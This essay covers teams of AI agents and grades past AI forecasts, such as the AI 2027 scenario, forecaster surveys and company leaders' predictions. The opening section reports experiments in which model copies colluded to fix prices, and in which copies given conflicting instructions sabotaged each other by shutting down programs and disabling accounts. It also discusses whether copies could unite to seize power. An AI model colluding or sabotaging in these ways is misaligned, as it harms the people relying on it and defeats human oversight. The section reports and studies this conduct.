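Even a team with a good division of labour can fail if its members want different things. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than people, because they don't have to compete for promotions or credit and each can predict the others' choices by considering its own. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. But fixing prices served each agent's own goal, so this does not show that copies are loyal to one another.

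Thinking alike did not always help. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but two players who cooperate do better than two who betray each other. In Anthropic's repeated version, the agents could talk and settled on the same strategy, but they all betrayed one another at the same time and lost most of the benefit. Identical copies might have cooperated instead, since each could reason that the others would choose as it did.

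In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions. It told each copy to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and did not tell it about the others. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them by shutting down their programs and disabling their accounts.

Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The improvement is encouraging, but copies with identical weights still fought over incompatible instructions. A company can try to avoid giving such instructions, though this gets harder with more agents and managers. METR has also studied how agents collaborated in a 2026 incident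 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The agents in Anthropic's experiments got their goals from their instructions. The results are therefore evidence about whether a company could run a large automated workforce, but much weaker evidence about whether copies would unite around a goal nobody had given them, which they would have to do to seize power.

### What would show that more agents can replace better ones

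The evidence so far mostly favours better agents. Four copies of a weaker model did far worse than four copies of Mythos 5 at pooling scattered facts. Coordinated agents using Opus 4.8 found 41 software flaws, compared with 266 for Mythos Preview, though the two groups may not have used the same number of tokens. However, John reports that on several tasks, market-based groups of limited agents outperformed a more powerful system working alone.

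The Kempner researchers plan to compare three ways of using the same computing budget: training a stronger model, giving one model longer to think, and dividing the work among many agents. For forecasts of automated research, the most useful version would repeat the open-ended research trials that single agents failed in 2026. Teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of one model would each attempt the projects. They would be compared with a newer model working alone and with groups of the same sizes whose copies work separately, with a judge selecting the best paper from each group. Every setup would have the same computing budget, and human experts would grade the papers without knowing which setup had produced them.

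If the teams beat both the newer model and the separate copies, and kept improving as they grew to 1,000 copies, more agents could substitute for better ones. If they beat only the newer model, the benefit would come from making more attempts, which companies could do without teamwork. If the gains stopped at around ten agents, a workforce of a million copies would mostly let a company run more projects at once.

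## How well have AI forecasts done so far?

Nobody can yet grade a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, or of AGI in 2050. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because it prevents anyone from checking whether events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But forecasters have made many smaller predictions, mostly about the next year or two, and some of those can now be graded.

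### AI 2027's first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded how their own scenario, *AI 2027*, had done by the end of 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. They averaged these estimates within categories, such as computing power, and then across categories. Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

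| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real problems in Python software. In the scenario, the best score rose by 13 points within a few months, but the actual rise was 2.5 points. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace with the scenario. AI's contribution to research was behind, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when they wrote the scenario.

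Most of the predictions without numbers came true. Agents impressed people in demonstrations but bungled ordinary tasks, and coding agents became popular while general assistants struggled to find users. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some of these predictions were easy because they described things that were already true in April 2025.

The 65% depends on how one averages. Counting all 15 numerical predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the method that gave the lower figure. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, put the world only about a month behind the scenario after six months, a pace of about 83%.

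In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to 70–90%. They had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, including the one they missed on SWE-bench, which may explain part of the rise. Their biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. They also conceded that China's government did not seem to have merged the country's AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. They were about right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind.

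AI progress is now ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on one of the most important measures and behind it on another. In August, AI's contribution to research was much further behind the scenario than most other measures, but by November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the forecasters put it five months ahead. Time horizons, however, have fallen behind. Under the forecasters' 2025 model, set to run at the scenario's speed, AI would complete tasks that take people three working weeks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about one working week, so its 80% horizon is probably about eight hours. Reaching three weeks would take almost four more doublings, or 14 months at the recent pace, though newer models will have closed some of the gap.

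### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which explains AI to the public, asked its readers and followers to forecast AI developments that year. Epoch AI worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so the group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress.

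| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
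| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because many forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", and OpenAI did raise it.

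The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. This was partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. People who expected faster technical progress than almost anyone else still underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry.

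### Experts, superforecasters and mathematics

Forecasts made before ChatGPT did much worse. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and superforecasters answer 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which have resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to AI developments that later happened.

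| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The errors on these four questions are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones, since anyone who failed to foresee how good language models would become would get all four wrong. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be far cheaper and carbon capture far more widespread by 2024 than they were.

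Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but still did not clearly beat the rule. This gives some support to forecasting AI by extending past trends, at least a few years ahead.

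An older contest on Metaculus shows a similar bias. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

AI's progress in mathematics has kept surprising forecasters. LEAP's experts gave AI a 60% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if spread evenly, and AI did so in little more than a year. Specialists have also underestimated AI's progress. A forecaster at Redwood Research expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he reports that it is about 20 times as long and calls the error "pretty clear".

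### What company leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies have more often erred by predicting advances too early. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, along with Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The small independent site had settled five predictions by September, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. But the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% hit rate is not a fair estimate of how often these people are right.

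Some of the misses are less clear than others. By September 2025, Claude Code was bringing in revenue for Anthropic at a rate of $500 million a year, which looks like at least one agent joining the workforce. Amodei's prediction may have nearly come true inside Anthropic, about a year late. If the company's engineers write no more by hand than they did before their output of code rose eightfold, AI must be producing at least seven eighths of it. But his remark alarmed people because it seemed to be about programmers everywhere, and AI can write a large share of the code without doing a large share of the work.

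Leaders can also meet targets they grade themselves. OpenAI declared that it had met its target of an automated research intern, but its agents complete just under half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, and whether that makes them equivalent to an intern is subjective.

Anthropic forecast extremely capable AI by early 2027, a date that is now close. Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the prediction had been more precise and had included predictions for the years in between. Without those, outsiders had to wait until the forecast date to learn whether Anthropic was on track.

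Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did supply such steps in *Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay that forecasts AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* finds that he was wrong to expect secret algorithms to give the US a lasting lead, and that AI revenue is well behind the path he sketched. It leaves open whether his AGI forecast will prove right.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review by investors, has the longest record of this kind. Of its 69 predictions for the following year, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The investors choose the questions and grade the answers themselves. The record is also hard to judge because the predictions had no probabilities attached, and being right half the time is excellent for long shots but poor for near-certainties.

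### Why a good year proves little about later milestones

A correct forecast is evidence for one view over another only if the two views led to different forecasts. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades. He thinks benchmark scores are weaker evidence of general ability than Eli Lifland thinks they are, and his long timeline does not depend on those scores rising slowly. If both men would have forecast a FrontierMath score of 40%, the actual score of 40.7% is no reason to prefer either man's date for AGI.

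A forecast of a benchmark score can be correct even when the benchmark is a poor guide to the ability it was built to measure. METR built RE-Bench to measure how far AI could automate AI research, and set a score of 1 at the level of human experts. The respondents correctly predicted that AI would pass that level in 2025, yet in the summer of 2026 agents were still failing at open-ended research projects.

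Using *AI 2027*'s grade as a forecast has the same problem. The scenario puts full coding automation at the start of 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year, 21 and 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 49 months, which is how Lifland and Kokotajlo got late 2027 to mid-2029. (Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, they moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030.) The calculation assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about the speed. But 2025 could look nearly the same whether AI research accelerates sharply in 2027 or stalls.

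Skill at short-term questions doesn't settle the matter either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the long-term risks. Superforecasters showed their skill on events less than a year away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites research in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions, which found that large crowds are also well calibrated, but with systematic bias in some of the areas that matter most.

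AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely something is if something else happens first. Most of the short AI timelines are conditional, since they assume that nobody slows development down.

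### What to make of large revisions

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, with the 2026 change amounting to years within three months. Such revisions can be a sign of honesty, because a forecaster who is paying attention changes a forecast when the evidence changes.

A large change in a forecast can also be a sign that the forecast was only loosely constrained. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and 90% by October 2070. Hardly any outcome would prove such a forecast wrong, and moving a tenth of the probability from late dates to early ones could shift its median by years.

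For a yes-or-no question, there is a rough test of whether somebody moves too much. Take a forecaster's first probability, p, and square every later change, including the final jump to 0% or 100% when the answer arrives. If the forecasts are sound, then on average

sum of the squared changes = p × (1 − p)

Kokotajlo at one point gave TED-AI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so the squared changes in his forecast, including the last one when the answer is known, should add up to about 0.19. His move to 23% in August added almost nothing. In November the group's forecasts ranged from 35% to 65%. A move to 35% would add 0.01, but a move to 65% would add 0.18, nearly the whole expected total, before the answer is known. One question can't show that a forecaster is overreacting, because the rule holds only on average. Over dozens of questions, though, a total that is consistently too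 large means that the forecaster is reacting to noise.

It is also unclear which evidence drove such a large revision in November. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting a speedup this large if it were real, and a 10% chance if the true speedup were smaller. A forecaster who started at 4%, the most that any version of the group's August model had allowed, should then raise the probability of a real speedup to only 20%. One who started at 25%, because the model might simply be wrong, should raise it to 67%. On these invented but reasonable numbers, accepting METR's figure requires giving up much of one's trust in the August model. Lifland and colleagues did conclude that the model had gone wrong, but a forecaster whose model has just failed should normally become less certain in both directions.

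In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility. He also thinks exponential growth makes dates so sensitive that a plan that works for only one date is a bad plan. If dates are that sensitive, large revisions to forecasts are unavoidable.

### Incentives and shared circles

AI companies gain investors and recruits when people believe their products will soon transform the world, and forecasters gain readers and donations when their forecasts are dramatic. The AI Futures Project also campaigns for a pause, which seems far more urgent if a Superhuman AI Researcher is one year away than if it is fifteen. Sceptics also have newsletters and reputations to protect.

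None of this shows that anyone is insincere. A person who sincerely expected superhuman AI in 2027 would also call for a pause, so the group may be campaigning because it believes its forecast. It spent most of 2025 moving its dates later, even though this weakened its case and brought some mockery. It has also published its errors in more detail than any AI company has.

Shared social circles are a more serious problem, because they make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. METR produces the time horizons that the AI Futures Project extrapolates, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that a METR researcher published a simplified version of the Project's model. When Kokotajlo estimated how much AI was speeding up programmers, he used a private estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and he partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland on how fast the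 speedup was growing. Redwood's post on Anthropic's forecast acknowledges comments from Kokotajlo, Lifland and two people now at METR. One of those two, Ajeya Cotra, came third in the AI Digest survey.

The formula for AI copies that make the same mistakes also applies to people. If the errors of five forecasters have a correlation of 0.6, the five provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent forecasters. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but when several members of this circle move their forecasts to 2027 in the same week because of the same report, it would be a mistake to count those changes as separate pieces of evidence.

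Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that outsiders test influential models as severely as they test climate models. Independence is hard to achieve even for them, since they thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, which suggests that one remedy is to have critics read drafts.

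People in the circle can reply that they disagree in public. Redwood Research predicted that Anthropic's forecast would fail, and METR's staff had thought a large speedup unlikely until they saw the company's data. They can also point out that outsiders did worse in the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters, who were mostly outsiders to AI with no stake in the answer, gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that followed, while the experts gave it 24.6%.
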